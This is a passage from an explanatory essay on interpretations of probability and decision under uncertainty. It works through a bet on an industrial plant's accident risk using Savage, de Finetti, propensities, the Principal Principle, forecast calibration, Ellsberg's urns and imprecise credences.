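Savage (1972) also started from preferences. *The Foundations of Statistics*, the revised edition of his 1954 book, sets out seven postulates for choices between acts whose consequences are uncertain. The best known is the sure-thing principle. If the owner would build a new fence knowing that an accident will happen next year, and would also build it knowing that none will, the owner should build it without waiting to find out.

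Savage's approach can also compare two events by offering the same prize on each. A person can choose between winning $1,000 if the plant has an accident and winning $1,000 if a ball drawn from an urn with 3 red balls out of 100 is red. Someone who prefers the urn has a credence below 3% in an accident. The size of the prize doesn't distort the result, because it is the same for both bets. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy all his postulates acts as if maximising expected utility with one particular set of credences.

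Critics have questioned how much "as if" shows about what a person believes. The same preferences can also fit a different rule of choice, with numbers that break the axioms, so it is unclear why the coherent numbers should count as the person's real beliefs. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, regards this kind of analysis as an argument by analogy between a decision and a gambler's choice in a pure game of chance. The analogy may or may not be good. In the plant example, the bettor knows how many balls are red but has nothing similar to count inside the plant.

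In the first edition of his book, Savage promised to justify the popular frequentist methods in terms of personal probability. In the preface to the revised edition, he admitted that he had failed to justify one method after another, and that "Freud alone could explain" why the promise had survived so many drafts. He now thought almost all tests like the one applied to the tea-taster's five cups were ill-founded. He still respected Neyman's school for recognising that inference is ultimately subjective.

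### Updating on the record

The axioms connect the credences that a person holds at one time. To learn from a record, the bettor also needs a rule for updating those credences. Under the usual rule, conditioning, a person who learns E and nothing more should set their new credence in X equal to their old conditional probability of X given E.

Suppose a bettor thinks that the plant's annual accident rate is either 1% or 10%, with a credence of 1/2 in each. Before seeing the record, the bettor's credence in an accident in any given year is 5.5%, so the bet looks unfavourable. A plant with the lower rate goes 24 years without an accident 78.6% of the time, and one with the higher rate does so only 8.0% of the time. After learning that there were no accidents, the bettor should have a credence of 78.6/(78.6 + 8.0), or about 91%, in the lower rate. The credence in an accident next year falls to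 91% × 1% + 9% × 10%, or about 1.8%, and the bet now looks favourable.

There is also a Dutch book argument for conditioning, which uses bets made at different times. For example, someone might give a flood a 10% chance, and an accident a 20% chance if there is a flood, but plan to raise that 20% to 30% when a flood comes. A bookmaker who knows her plan buys a ticket from her for $20 that pays $100 if there is an accident, with the $20 refunded if there is no flood. He also sells her a ticket for $1 that pays $10 if there is a flood. If there is no flood, she has lost $1. If there is a flood, she makes $9 on the second ticket, but she is now willing to pay $30 for an accident ticket that cancels the one she sold for $20. She loses $10 on the accident tickets, so she is again down $1. Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, works through a similar case with three bets and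 a certain loss of two cents.

The argument applies to someone who follows an announced plan, not to someone who sincerely has second thoughts. As Berkovitz explains, de Finetti distinguished updating an opinion, which means keeping it and applying it to new information, from revising it because it was careless or left something out. He thought real people need to do both.

### Three priors, one record

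A bettor will usually consider more than two possible accident rates. Statisticians often choose a prior from the family of beta distributions, because updating them takes only addition. Beta(a, b) gives each accident rate p a weight proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1), which implies a credence of a/(a + b) in an accident in the first year. After n years with s accidents, the credence in an accident the following year is:

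(a + s) / (a + b + n)

So the prior has the same effect as an imaginary earlier record of *a* accidents in *a* + *b* years. Beta(1,1) is the uniform prior, which spreads credence evenly over all rates from 0 to 100%. Someone familiar with well-run plants might choose Beta(1,99), which is equivalent to a record of one accident in 100 years. Someone who has seen the same equipment fail elsewhere might choose Beta(3,17), which is equivalent to three accidents in 20 years.

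| Prior | Credence in an accident before the record | After 24 safe years | Expected value of the bet | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1,1) | 50% | 1/26 = 3.8% | $9,600 | Accept |
| Beta(1,99) | 1% | 1/124 = 0.8% | $41,500 | Accept |
| Beta(3,17) | 15% | 3/44 = 6.8% | −$21,600 | Refuse |

All three bettors are coherent, have seen the same record and update by the same rule, but if they consider only expected value, two accept and one refuses. The third would accept after 44 safe years, 20 more than the plant has. A bettor with the uniform prior would already have accepted after 20. Both figures are well below the 62 years that the confidence-bound rule requires. An accident next year would raise the first bettor's credence to 7.4%, and that bettor would then refuse, but the second bettor's credence would rise only to 1.6%.

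Now suppose the record covers 1,000 years, perhaps combined from many similar plants, and contains 10 accidents. The three credences become 11/1,002, 11/1,100 and 13/1,020, or 1.1%, 1.0% and 1.3%. All three bettors accept, and their expected values differ by less than $3,000, compared with about $63,000 after 24 years.

The influence of the priors here depends more on the number of accidents than on the number of years. With no accidents, the numerators of the three fractions are 1, 1 and 3, and they come entirely from the priors. With ten accidents, they are 11, 11 and 13, and they come mostly from the record. Even after 1,000 years without an accident, the third bettor's credence would be about 0.29%, roughly three times that of each of the other two. All three would accept the owner's bet, but they would disagree again if the penalty were $20 million, because the break-even probability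 would then be about 0.25%. Priors therefore matter most for rare harms, where even a long record may contain few or no cases.

De Finetti expected differences between priors to fade only if the priors were fairly spread out and the evidence was informative enough. If an engineer is certain that the accident rate is at most 1%, conditioning will never raise their credence in an accident above 1%, however many accidents happen.

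The uniform prior is not a neutral starting point either. In the eighteenth century Pierre-Simon Laplace used it to calculate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow, then added that anyone who understands why the sun rises should be far more confident than his formula implied. For the plant, the uniform prior implies a 50% credence in an accident in the first year, which few people would have about a plant licensed to open. De Finetti warned against applying a standard procedure to avoid thinking, and against picking a number carelessly because it was "only" subjective. He wanted people to imagine how things might go, compare the case with others, and ask why other people had arrived at different figures.

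### Why frequencies should move beliefs

All three bettors spoke of an unknown accident rate, which sounds like the objective probability that de Finetti rejected. He could do without it because of a theorem about a kind of symmetry in people's credences.

Suppose a bettor thinks that if there are two accidents in 24 years, they are as likely to come in years 3 and 17 as in years 10 and 11 or any other pair, and takes the same view of every other number of accidents. The order then makes no difference to the bettor's credences, and the years are exchangeable for that bettor. De Finetti's representation theorem applies to series that could go on for ever. It shows that anyone who judges such a series exchangeable has exactly the same credences as someone who believes that every year has the same unknown accident rate, that the years are independent given that rate, and that some prior describes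 the uncertainty about it. In symbols, the credence in any particular sequence of n years with k accidents is

∫ p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) f(p) dp, taken from p = 0 to p = 1,

where f(p) is the weight that the prior gives to the rate p. With the uniform prior, this comes to 1/25 for 24 safe years in a row and 1/26 for 25 in a row. Dividing the second by the first gives 25/26 as the credence that a 25th year will be safe after 24 safe ones, which leaves 1/26 for an accident. The bettor could have started from these credences about runs of safe years, without believing in a hidden rate, and reached the same decision about the bet.

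The theorem also explains how someone can learn from frequencies without assuming objective probabilities. A bettor who considers the years exchangeable but is unsure of the accident rate will move towards the observed share of years with accidents as the record grows, unless their prior rules that share out. A bettor who is certain that each year has an independent 3% probability of an accident will not learn from the record, and will still say 3% after ten accidents in a row.

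D'Agostini illustrates the difference with six boxes that look alike and contain five balls each. One has no white balls, the next has one, and so on up to five. Someone picks a box at random, draws a white ball, puts it back and prepares to draw again. The probability of white was 50% for the first draw and is 73% for the second. No box would produce 73% white balls in the long run, because the possible frequencies are 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. D'Agostini concludes that the 73% describes a state of mind, although everyone who does the calculation gets the same number. A frequentist could reply that 73% is the long-run share of white balls when the whole procedure is repeated with a new box each time, counting only the trials in which the first ball was white. That frequency is correct, but a person holding one box wants the probability for that box.

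The series must be one that could go on for ever. Someone might be certain that exactly one accident will happen in the plant's first 25 years, and think it equally likely to happen in any of them. Those 25 years are exchangeable for this person too. But after 24 safe years, this person will be certain of an accident in the 25th, which is the opposite of what the other bettors have learned from the same record.

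Coherence doesn't require anyone to judge a series exchangeable. Someone who thinks the plant's equipment is wearing out will expect more accidents in later years, so the order matters to them. De Finetti also described partial exchangeability, in which a person treats cases as interchangeable within each group but not between groups. A bettor could treat this plant's years as one group and the years of other plants with the same design as another. The other plants' record could then influence the bettor's credence about this plant without being combined with its record into a single series. Choosing a reference class then becomes a judgement about which cases are alike, and by how much, on which two careful people can still differ.

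### "Probability does not exist"

De Finetti printed "Probability does not exist" in capitals in the preface to his *Theory of Probability* (1974). Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “Probability Does Not Exist”*, complains that people quote these words without the explanation that follows, where de Finetti says he wants readers to give up the superstition of "objective" probabilities. He meant that the world doesn't contain probabilities in the way it contains masses and temperatures. He had no doubt that people have degrees of belief. The statistician Dawid (2018), in *Bruno de Finetti’s Objectivity*, likewise insists that for de Finetti a person's probabilities should take full account of what they know, so "subjective" did not mean arbitrary.

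Costa criticizes Spiegelhalter's 2024 essay. As a student, Spiegelhalter had a mentor who was translating de Finetti's book, and he agrees that most probabilities are judgements. He ends the Scientific American version of the essay by saying that probability probably doesn't exist in the everyday world, but that it is often useful to act as if it did. Costa objects that this turns probability into a convenient fiction. For de Finetti, probability was the logic of coherent belief, and people who ignored it would contradict themselves.

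The objection is a fair criticism of the last line of Spiegelhalter's essay, but less fair to the argument before it. There he describes the representation theorem and says people should act as if they believed in objective chances, which follows from de Finetti's proof. The closing line uses "probability" for both chances and credences, but only the chances are fictions. The first bettor's 3.8% is an opinion the bettor really has.

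Costa also contrasts de Finetti with instrumentalists, who regard a theory as a tool rather than a description of reality, but Berkovitz thinks de Finetti was one. In lectures late in his life, de Finetti agreed that probabilistic theories cannot be refuted, since every possible result is compatible with them, but thought it reasonable to replace them when they stopped being successful. The two readings differ less than they seem to, because a credence can be both a real opinion and a tool for dealing with uncertainty.

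In a blog post titled *Why probability probably doesn’t exist*, Gelman (2025) objected to singling out probability. He agreed that it doesn't exist, but only in the sense that straight lines and real numbers don't, since all of them belong to mathematical models. One reader replied that a triangle drawn on the ground stays the same when someone measures it, while the probability that a baseball team won yesterday's game changes from 0.54 to 1 when the result comes in. De Finetti's view easily explains this change, because only the observer's knowledge of the game changed.

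Costa compares de Finetti's position with that of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who also thought that probability describes people's knowledge and not the world. But Jaynes held that two rational people with the same information should, at least ideally, assign the same probabilities. If the three bettors had the same information before they saw the plant's record, he would say that at least two of them had chosen the wrong prior. De Finetti would ask each of them to think harder, and if they still disagreed, he would accept all three figures.

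## Chance, evidence and models as standards for belief

Many philosophers, unlike de Finetti, would not accept all three bettors' figures. They think that if one bettor puts an accident at 0.8% and another at 6.8%, at least one of them is mistaken, whatever happens next year. This requires a standard outside the bettors' own opinions for their credences to match. The standard might be a physical tendency of the plant or the support that the available evidence gives. More recent work looks instead at how a forecasting method performs over many cases.

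### Propensities

The philosopher Karl Popper gave up the frequency view in the 1950s because it could not make sense of short series. He imagined a very long series of throws of a loaded die that lands on six a quarter of the time, with three throws of a fair die mixed in. The share of sixes in the whole series is still 1/4, but most people would give each of the three fair throws a 1/6 probability of landing on six. Three throws can't contain a one-sixth share of sixes, so Popper concluded that the probability belongs to the conditions that produce a throw. He called it a propensity. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, compares it to the propensity of a lump of arsenic to kill someone who swallows it.

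On this view, a plant can have a 3% propensity for an accident next year even if its owner demolishes it tomorrow. Replacing a bad weld lowers the propensity at once, although the accident record will take decades to show any difference.

It is much harder to say how anyone could measure a propensity. Dawid finds little guidance on this except to look at frequencies. Some versions of the theory define propensities by the behaviour of repeated trials, which again leaves next year's accident without a probability of its own.

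Popper's definition also gives a deterministic set-up a propensity of 0 or 1. If the exact state of every valve and weld determines whether an accident will happen, a propensity of 3% can only belong to a less detailed description, such as "a plant of this design on this maintenance schedule". Someone has to choose that description, much as a frequentist has to choose a reference class.

Paul Humphreys raised a more technical problem for the propensity view in 1985. A cracked weld may have a tendency to cause an accident, but an accident has no tendency to cause a crack that was there a month earlier. Yet an investigator can use the axioms of probability to calculate the probability of the crack given the accident, so at least some conditional probabilities can't be propensities.

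### The Principal Principle

Suppose the plant does have a chance of an accident, whether a propensity or something else. David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, published in 1980, proposed a rule for how that chance should affect belief. It is known as the Principal Principle, and it tells people who know the chance of an event to adopt it as their credence. *Lewis on chance*, a set of notes hosted by New York University, gives his first version, which amounts to this:

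C(A | X and E) = x

Here A is the accident, X is the statement that its chance is x, E is any admissible evidence, and C is a reasonable set of credences before any evidence. Roughly, evidence is admissible if it bears on the accident only by bearing on its chance. The log of 24 safe years is admissible, but a newspaper from the end of next year is not. A bettor who knows that the chance is 3% should therefore have a credence of 3%, however many safe years the log shows.

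The bettor in the previous section who was unsure whether the accident rate was 1% or 10% already reasoned this way. To update on the record, the bettor needed a credence in 24 safe years given a 1% rate, and used that rate to calculate it. The Principal Principle justifies this step for someone who believes in chances, while de Finetti's theorem allows the same calculation without assuming that chances exist.

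People seldom know the chance of a rare accident. When they don't, the principle implies that their credence should be an average of the possible chances, weighted by how likely they consider each one. The three bettors can all do this and still disagree, because their weights differ and 24 safe years do little to narrow the possibilities. Dawid describes the principle as applying when someone learns the chance "(don't ask how!)", and points out that it doesn't help anyone estimate one.

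Lewis also thought that chances other than 0 and 1 require an indeterministic world. If the state of the plant already determines whether it will have an accident, the chance is 0 or 1, and the bettor's average over possible chances is just their credence that the chance is 1. That is the same as their credence that the accident will happen, so the principle is true but uninformative.

### What the evidence supports

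A seismologist who says that California will probably have a major earthquake this decade, given the geological data, may mean that the data support this prediction, rather than stating a chance or a personal degree of confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a similar sentence to illustrate evidential support. On the philosopher Timothy Williamson's account in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), the evidential probability of a hypothesis for a person is its probability conditional on everything that person knows. The calculation starts from a measure of how plausible hypotheses are before any investigation. This measure need not match anyone's actual credences.

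Suppose a foreman has read reports that support a 4% probability of an accident, but his bonus depends on a safe year and his credence in an accident is only 0.1%. If his credences are coherent, de Finetti would find no error in them, whereas on Williamson's view the foreman is overconfident. Williamson counts only knowledge as evidence, so if a safety valve's certificate is forged, the foreman's sincere belief that the valve works is not part of his evidence.

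Evidential probability is, in one respect, a better guide for a bettor than chance. In the earlier example of the hidden crack, the chance of an accident was close to 1, but a bettor can act only on what the evidence supports.

Using this standard requires an actual number, but Williamson gave no formula for the starting measure. Dawid complains that the older "logical" theories of Harold Jeffreys and Rudolf Carnap also offer no routine way to calculate a value. The oldest method, which John Maynard Keynes named the principle of indifference, is to divide probability equally among the possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. It gives an accident a probability of 1/2 if the possibilities are "accident" and "no accident", but 2/3 if they are "fire", "leak" and "no accident". The encyclopedia adds that judging evidence to be evenly balanced already seems to require probabilities.

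So each of the three bettors can claim that the evidence supports their figure, and no agreed calculation will settle who is right. But they at least have to defend their figures by discussing valves, welds and other plants, rather than just reporting what they feel.

### Angelina Jolie's 87%

In May 2013, the actress Angelina Jolie wrote in the New York Times about her decision to have a preventive double mastectomy. She carried a faulty BRCA1 gene, and her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%. She added that "the risk is different in the case of each woman", so she seems to have understood the figure as specific to her.

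Dawid thinks the 87% figure for Angelina Jolie's risk of breast cancer probably came from the website of Myriad Genetics, a testing company. The website stated that people with a mutation in BRCA1 or BRCA2 have risks of "up to 87%" of developing breast cancer by the age of 70. That figure is a maximum for a group that includes people whose mutation is in a different gene from Jolie's. Dawid asks whether Jolie or her doctors were right to treat it as her individual risk.

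A frequentist could justify this if the women in the data were the same as Jolie in every relevant respect. Someone who takes probabilities to be credences needs only to know nothing that distinguishes her from the others. Even that condition is hard to meet for a doctor who knows the patient's age and medical history.

Dawid shows that the same person can also belong to two equally sensible groups. Suppose Karl, a student about to take a statistics exam, has failed 10% of his other exams, while 40% of the other students fail statistics. Knowing only this, someone could treat Karl's exams as interchangeable and put his risk of failing at 10%, or treat the students as interchangeable and put it at 40%. A good forecast would combine his ability with the difficulty of the exam, but it is far from obvious how.

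A person's estimated risk might settle at one value as doctors took more and more facts into account. Dawid calls this value the "deep" risk, but sees little evidence that it exists. Such evidence would be hard to collect, because each added fact shrinks the group of people who share all the facts, as it did for von Mises's Mr. X.

He then reverses the approach, starting with forecasts for individuals and checking them against groups. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain is calibrated over the year, even though it may have rained on every odd-numbered day. A stricter test requires calibration on every group of days that someone could pick out using the forecaster's own information. Dawid proved that if two forecasters use the same information and both pass this test, their probabilities must eventually become almost identical.

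This comes close to giving each individual a correct risk without assuming that such risks exist in nature. But the result holds only in an endless series, so a forecaster could change the figures for any finite number of people, including Jolie, and still pass the tests. The result also depends on the information used, and no method is guaranteed to pass the tests whatever happens.

Dawid's own policy is more modest. Asked for the risk that a prisoner called Cain will commit a violent act if released, he would consider everything he knows about Cain and others, then state the odds at which he would bet. Other people could decide how far to trust him by checking his forecasts about many prisoners. They could not compare his figure with Cain's objective risk, because Dawid says of objective individual risks that "there are no such things!" By the same reasoning, the 87% describes a group.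 Jolie's doctors could use it to form a judgement about her, but they did not have to adopt it as their final figure.

### Reconciling two forecasters

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) shows that two experts who accept the same data can't disagree forever about individual risks across a large population, even if no individual has a true risk to discover. The paper's method uses their disagreement to pick out a reference class.

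Suppose two models estimate the risk of an accident at each of 1,000 plants over the next year, and differ substantially on 200 of them. For each of those 200, model A gives 2% and model B gives 8%, so A predicts four accidents in the group and B predicts 16. If 14 happen, the observed share is 7%, and A was clearly wrong about the group. A's owner then adds five percentage points to its forecasts for those plants, which leaves them only one point below B's.

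The correction also makes A more accurate. Its average squared error falls by the group's share of all plants multiplied by the square of the correction, here 0.2 × 0.05² = 0.0005. If the models still disagree about many other plants, the owners repeat the process for those plants. The process has to end, because each round reduces one model's error by at least a minimum amount and the error can't fall below zero.

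The procedure guarantees that forecasters will agree, but not that their forecasts are true. The paper compares a world where every day has a 50% probability of rain with one where God picked the rainy days at random before the start of time. No one could use weather records to tell the two worlds apart, and two forecasters who both give 50% every day would have no disagreement to reconcile in either world.

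The models will also still differ on a few people. Roth and colleagues call one of them Kasey and admit that they can say nothing about his true probability. Because there are few such cases, they suggest referring them to a panel of experts, or giving these people the benefit of the doubt by using the more favourable forecast. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) accordingly separates predictions about one individual, where the choice of reference class remains a problem, from predictions about many, where it largely goes away. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) describes an extension by Du and colleagues that also makes the models agree on the best action in each case, which for the bettor would be to accept or refuse the bet.

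Someone betting on one plant is in Kasey's position, and rare harms make the data problem worse. The general guarantee requires roughly ten million records, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, to bring two models within one percentage point of each other on about 90% of cases. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the largest reference class in the earlier example had only 10,000 plant-years. Two models that differ by one percentage point could also disagree about whether to bet, since the bet is favourable at a 4% risk but not at 5%.

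### Probabilities as the output of prediction methods

In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Benedikt Höltgen (2026) drops the idea of a true probability. He argues that every probability is the output of a prediction method, which has two parts. One is an abstraction, a description that keeps only some facts about the situation. The other is a predictor, a function that turns the abstraction into a number for the event. For a rain forecast, the abstraction might be temperature and pressure readings, and the predictor might be a computer model.

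Even probabilities in a casino fit this description. Someone betting on an 8-sided and a 20-sided die ignores the croupier and the table, considers only the symmetry of the dice, and gives each face a probability of 1/8 on the first and 1/20 on the second. These figures look objective because further information hardly ever improves on them, though it sometimes can. In the 1960s, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette results better than the standard odds, and they used it successfully in casinos.

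In Jolie's case, the abstraction was "a woman with this mutation" and the predictor was essentially a table of past cases. Doctors who used a narrower category, or a different table for the same category, might have got a different number. Höltgen's answer to Dawid's question is that Jolie was right to treat the 87% as her own risk, provided she understood that a model had constructed it. He thinks every probability is constructed this way, so there was no truer figure for her doctors to find.

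For the same reason, he doesn't think choosing a reference class is a real problem. The four classes in the plant example correspond to four prediction methods, and a bettor should choose the one likely to be calibrated on the cases that matter to them. This is good advice for an insurer, who can list those cases. It helps less when someone is betting on one plant for one year, because only one case matters to them.

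### When expected utility equals what people receive

Höltgen calls a set of predictions calibrated if the probabilities, which don't need to be equal, add up to the number of predicted events that happen. If a forecaster gives five plants accident probabilities of 10%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 30%, the sum is 1, so the set is calibrated if exactly one plant has an accident.

His main theorem concerns a person making many decisions. Write yᵢ = 1 if event i happens and 0 if it doesn't, pᵢ for its predicted probability, and uᵢ(1) and uᵢ(0) for the person's utility in each case. Suppose the predictions are calibrated within every group of cases that have the same utility if the event happens, and within every group that have the same utility if it doesn't. Then:

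Σ [yᵢuᵢ(1) + (1 − yᵢ)uᵢ(0)] = Σ [pᵢuᵢ(1) + (1 − pᵢ)uᵢ(0)]

The left side is the total utility the person actually receives, and the right side is the sum of the expected utilities. They are equal because calibration gives the correct number of events at each level of utility, and the total doesn't depend on which events they are.

Höltgen illustrates this with an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day loses 1 unit of utility, going without it on a wet day loses 3, and the other two outcomes lose nothing. If the probability of rain is p, the expected utility is −(1 − p) with the umbrella and −3p without it. These are equal at p = 25%, so a person who wants to maximize expected utility should carry the umbrella whenever the forecast probability of rain is above 25%.

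Suppose the forecast is 10% on 60 days and 60% on 40 days. If it is calibrated at both levels, it rains on 6 of the 60 days and 24 of the 40. The policies then compare as follows:

| Policy | 60 days at 10% | 40 days at 60% | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry above 25% | −18 | −16 | −34 |
| Always carry | −54 | −16 | −70 |
| Never carry | −18 | −72 | −90 |

The expected utilities for the first policy are 60 × −0.3 = −18 and 40 × −0.4 = −16, which match the utilities received. If it had rained on 20 of the 60 days with a 10% forecast, going without the umbrella on those days would have yielded a utility of −60, not −18.

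Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast very useful. A forecaster who gives 30% every day is also calibrated over these 100 days, but anyone following that forecast would always carry the umbrella and end up with −70. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, note that one calibrated forecaster can give a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and another 30%. The two forecasts don't contradict each other, because each is an average over a different set of days.

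The equal-utility condition matters when stakes vary. Suppose a forecaster estimates a 5% risk of an accident at each of 100 small plants and 100 large ones. An accident costs $10,000 at a small plant and $1,000,000 at a large one. Ten accidents happen, as predicted, but all at large plants. The forecasts are calibrated overall, yet the losses come to $10 million instead of the expected $5.05 million.

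Suppose a bettor makes the owner's bet on 100 separate plants, each with a predicted accident probability of 3%. If exactly three plants have accidents, the bettor wins $4.85 million and loses $3 million. The net gain of $1.85 million is 100 times the expected value of a single bet, $18,500. This is a firmer reason for using expected value than coherence provides, because it concerns money the bettor actually receives. But the theorem is simple arithmetic, as Höltgen more or less acknowledges, and the argument depends entirely on whether the predictions will be calibrated.

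### Too few decisions for calibration

Höltgen expects calibration because most large samples resemble the population they come from. If a method's average error over a whole population is 20 percentage points, at most about 10% of samples of 200 cases will make the error look smaller than five points, and at most 0.4% of samples of 500 will. A method with a good record over many cases will therefore usually do well on similar cases, as long as the record is not a biased sample.

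An error of 20 percentage points is very large for a rare harm. With the same formula, a bettor would need about 60,000 past forecasts to have at most a 5% risk of missing an average error of one point. The formula covers the worst case, and rare events need fewer forecasts, but detecting that a method gives 4% where the true share is 5% would still take more than a thousand cases.

A good record also doesn't guarantee calibration on a single bet. If the predicted chance of an accident is 3%, there will be either one accident or none, so the result can't match the prediction exactly.

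Höltgen accepts this limit. He thinks it "too big of an assumption" that predictions will be calibrated over the few high-stakes decisions a person makes, such as choosing a treatment for breast cancer. Past calibration still gives the person some reason to rely on the prediction, but he suggests that risk aversion may be more sensible here than with many small decisions. He proposes representing this caution with a lower and an upper probability instead of a single one. If the bettor's range for the plant were 1% to 7%, the expected value of the bet would lie between $39,500 and −$23,500, and a cautious bettor could decide by the lower figure and refuse.

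## Deciding with a range of probabilities

Höltgen would let a cautious bettor replace a single probability with a lower and an upper one, in case a prediction is inaccurate. Some philosophers and economists instead defend ranges because they think thin evidence may not support any single number, so a bettor who settles on 3% for the plant has no better grounds for it than for 2% or 6%.

### Risk and uncertainty

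In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) tried to explain why businesses make profits. He argued that if a firm knew the probability of every outcome, the losses on a large number of ventures would become a predictable cost like any other, and competition would leave no profit. Profit therefore depends on people acting on opinion and partial knowledge. Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they can't. He put decisions about unique events in the second group, along with decisions made without known frequencies or calculations from symmetry. A bet on one plant with a 24-year record has at least some of these features.

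Followers of Ramsey and Savage could answer that people's choices between bets reveal their credences even in such cases. To defend Knight's distinction, someone had to find reasonable choices that no set of credences could explain.

### Ellsberg's urns

The economist Daniel Ellsberg described such choices in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). He asked people to imagine two urns. Urn I holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and Urn II holds 50 of each. Players win $100 if they draw the colour they bet on. Most people didn't care which colour they bet on, but they preferred to draw from Urn II for either colour.

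If those preferences reveal credences, such a person has a credence below 50% that a ball from Urn I will be red and a credence below 50% that it will be black. The ball must be one or the other, so the two credences should add up to 100%. Knight had considered a similar urn and thought that a man who didn't know its contents would have to bet as if the chances were equal.

Another of Ellsberg's urns holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. He offered four bets on a single draw:

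| Bet | Wins $100 on | Expected value if none of the 60 is black | Expected value if all 60 are black |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Red | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| II | Black | $0 | $66.67 |
| III | Red or yellow | $100 | $33.33 |
| IV | Black or yellow | $66.67 | $66.67 |

Given a choice between I and II, and then between III and IV, people most often pick I and IV. Choosing I over II suggests they think red is more likely than black. Choosing IV over III suggests the opposite, because a yellow ball wins both of those bets. No credences fit both choices. The pattern also violates Savage's sure-thing principle, since the two pairs of bets differ only in what a yellow ball pays, and within each pair it pays the same.

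Ellsberg put hypothetical choices to colleagues, many of them leading decision theorists, without running a controlled experiment. He let them reconsider after he had explained which axiom they were breaking. Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu kept to the axioms. Others broke them "cheerfully, even with gusto", and some, including Savage himself, broke them and didn't want to change their answers. Later experimenters have often found the same pattern, although some have found it less common than people suppose.

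Suspicion could also explain why someone refuses both sides of a bet. Someone offering a bet on an urn with hidden contents may have filled it to make the player lose, and the plant's owner may know about a cracked weld. A suspicious bettor can have a single credence in an accident and still refuse both sides, because the offer is evidence that the other party knows something.

### A set of credences

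An imprecise credence is a set of credences that a person holds at once, often all the numbers in some range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) suggests thinking of the set as a committee. Each member has a coherent credence in every statement, and the person holds a definite view only where the members agree.

An imprecise credence is different from uncertainty about the accident rate. The earlier bettor with the uniform prior was very unsure of the rate but had exactly one credence in an accident next year, 3.8%. An imprecise credence is also different from a precise one that is hard to discover by introspection, because there is no single number to discover.

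*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) argues against using a range of probabilities, but it gives a well-known example of when one might be useful. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and an onlooker has to decide how confident to be that the next object will be toothpaste. It seems wrong to say 54%, and more computing power wouldn't help. The onlooker might do better to say somewhere between 10% and 80%.

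### The worst-case rule

A range doesn't tell anyone how to act without a rule for choosing. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published the best-known one in 1989. For each act, the decision-maker works out the expected value under every credence in the set and notes the lowest. They then choose the act whose lowest expected value is highest. Writing P for the set of credences:

choose the act *a* with the largest value of min E_p(*a*), taken over every p in P

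The rule compares the bets' lowest expected values rather than their worst outcomes. In Ellsberg's example, the lowest expected values are $33.33 for bet I, $0 for II, $33.33 for III and $66.67 for IV, so someone who follows the rule picks I over II and IV over III, as most people do. Someone who considered only the worst outcomes would be indifferent between the four bets, because the worst outcome of each is winning nothing.

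Suppose a bettor has heard the plant engineer's 1% and the neighbour's 10%, sees no reason to trust one more than the other, and adopts the whole range between them. If the bettor took the opposite side of the owner's bet, they would pay $50,000 after a safe year and receive $1,000,000 after an accident.

| Choice | Expected value at 1% | Expected value at 10% | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the owner's bet | $39,500 | −$55,000 | −$55,000 |
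| Take the opposite side | −$39,500 | $55,000 | −$39,500 |
| Refuse both | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The bettor refuses both sides of the bet. Someone with a single credence who considers only expected value would accept one side, unless that credence were exactly 4.76%. The range also gives the bettor separate buying and selling prices instead of de Finetti's one fair price. For a ticket that pays $1,050,000 after an accident, the bettor would pay at most $10,500 and sell for no less than $105,000.

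Only the top of the range affects whether the bettor accepts the owner's bet. The bettor would refuse with a range of 9% to 10%, just as with 1% to 10%, although the narrower range reflects much more agreement. The bettor would accept with a range of 1% to 4% but refuse with 1% to 5%, so someone who uses a range because they think the evidence is too thin to support a precise credence still needs a fairly precise upper limit.

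Ellsberg proposed a milder rule that also uses a best estimate. It multiplies the expected value at that estimate by ρ, a number from 0 to 1 for the person's confidence in it, and multiplies the lowest expected value by 1 − ρ. If the bettor's best estimate is 3%, the bet scores:

ρ × $18,500 − (1 − ρ) × $55,000

This is above zero if ρ is more than about 75%. Ellsberg thought many people choose roughly this way, acting as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest. But the bettor then has to give a figure for confidence as well as a range and an estimate.

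### How much 50% can express

Defenders of single credences can deny that a probability should show how much a person knows. The blogger Scott Alexander argues this in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, using three cases: a fair coin, a coin that may be biased towards either side, and a process with two groups of outcomes, such as a roulette wheel or an election, where someone has labelled one group "heads" without saying which. He puts the probability of heads at 50% in all three. In his view the number describes the balance between the outcomes, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence is behind it can ask.

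He points out that ordinary language works the same way. He answers "no" when asked whether vaccines cause autism, because dozens of excellent studies have found that they don't. He also answers "no" when asked whether drinking monkey blood causes autism, because nobody has ever suggested it and it would be weird if it did.

A person with single credences can still represent the difference between the coins, because the credences respond differently to new evidence. After ten heads in a row, someone certain that a coin is fair still has a credence of 50% in heads on the next toss, while someone who began with a uniform prior over the coin's possible biases has a credence of 92%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants this but objects that the difference in how credences respond gives no reason to prefer a bet on the fair coin before the first toss. Defenders of single credences can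 answer that nothing justifies that preference, since both bets offer the same prize at the same probability.

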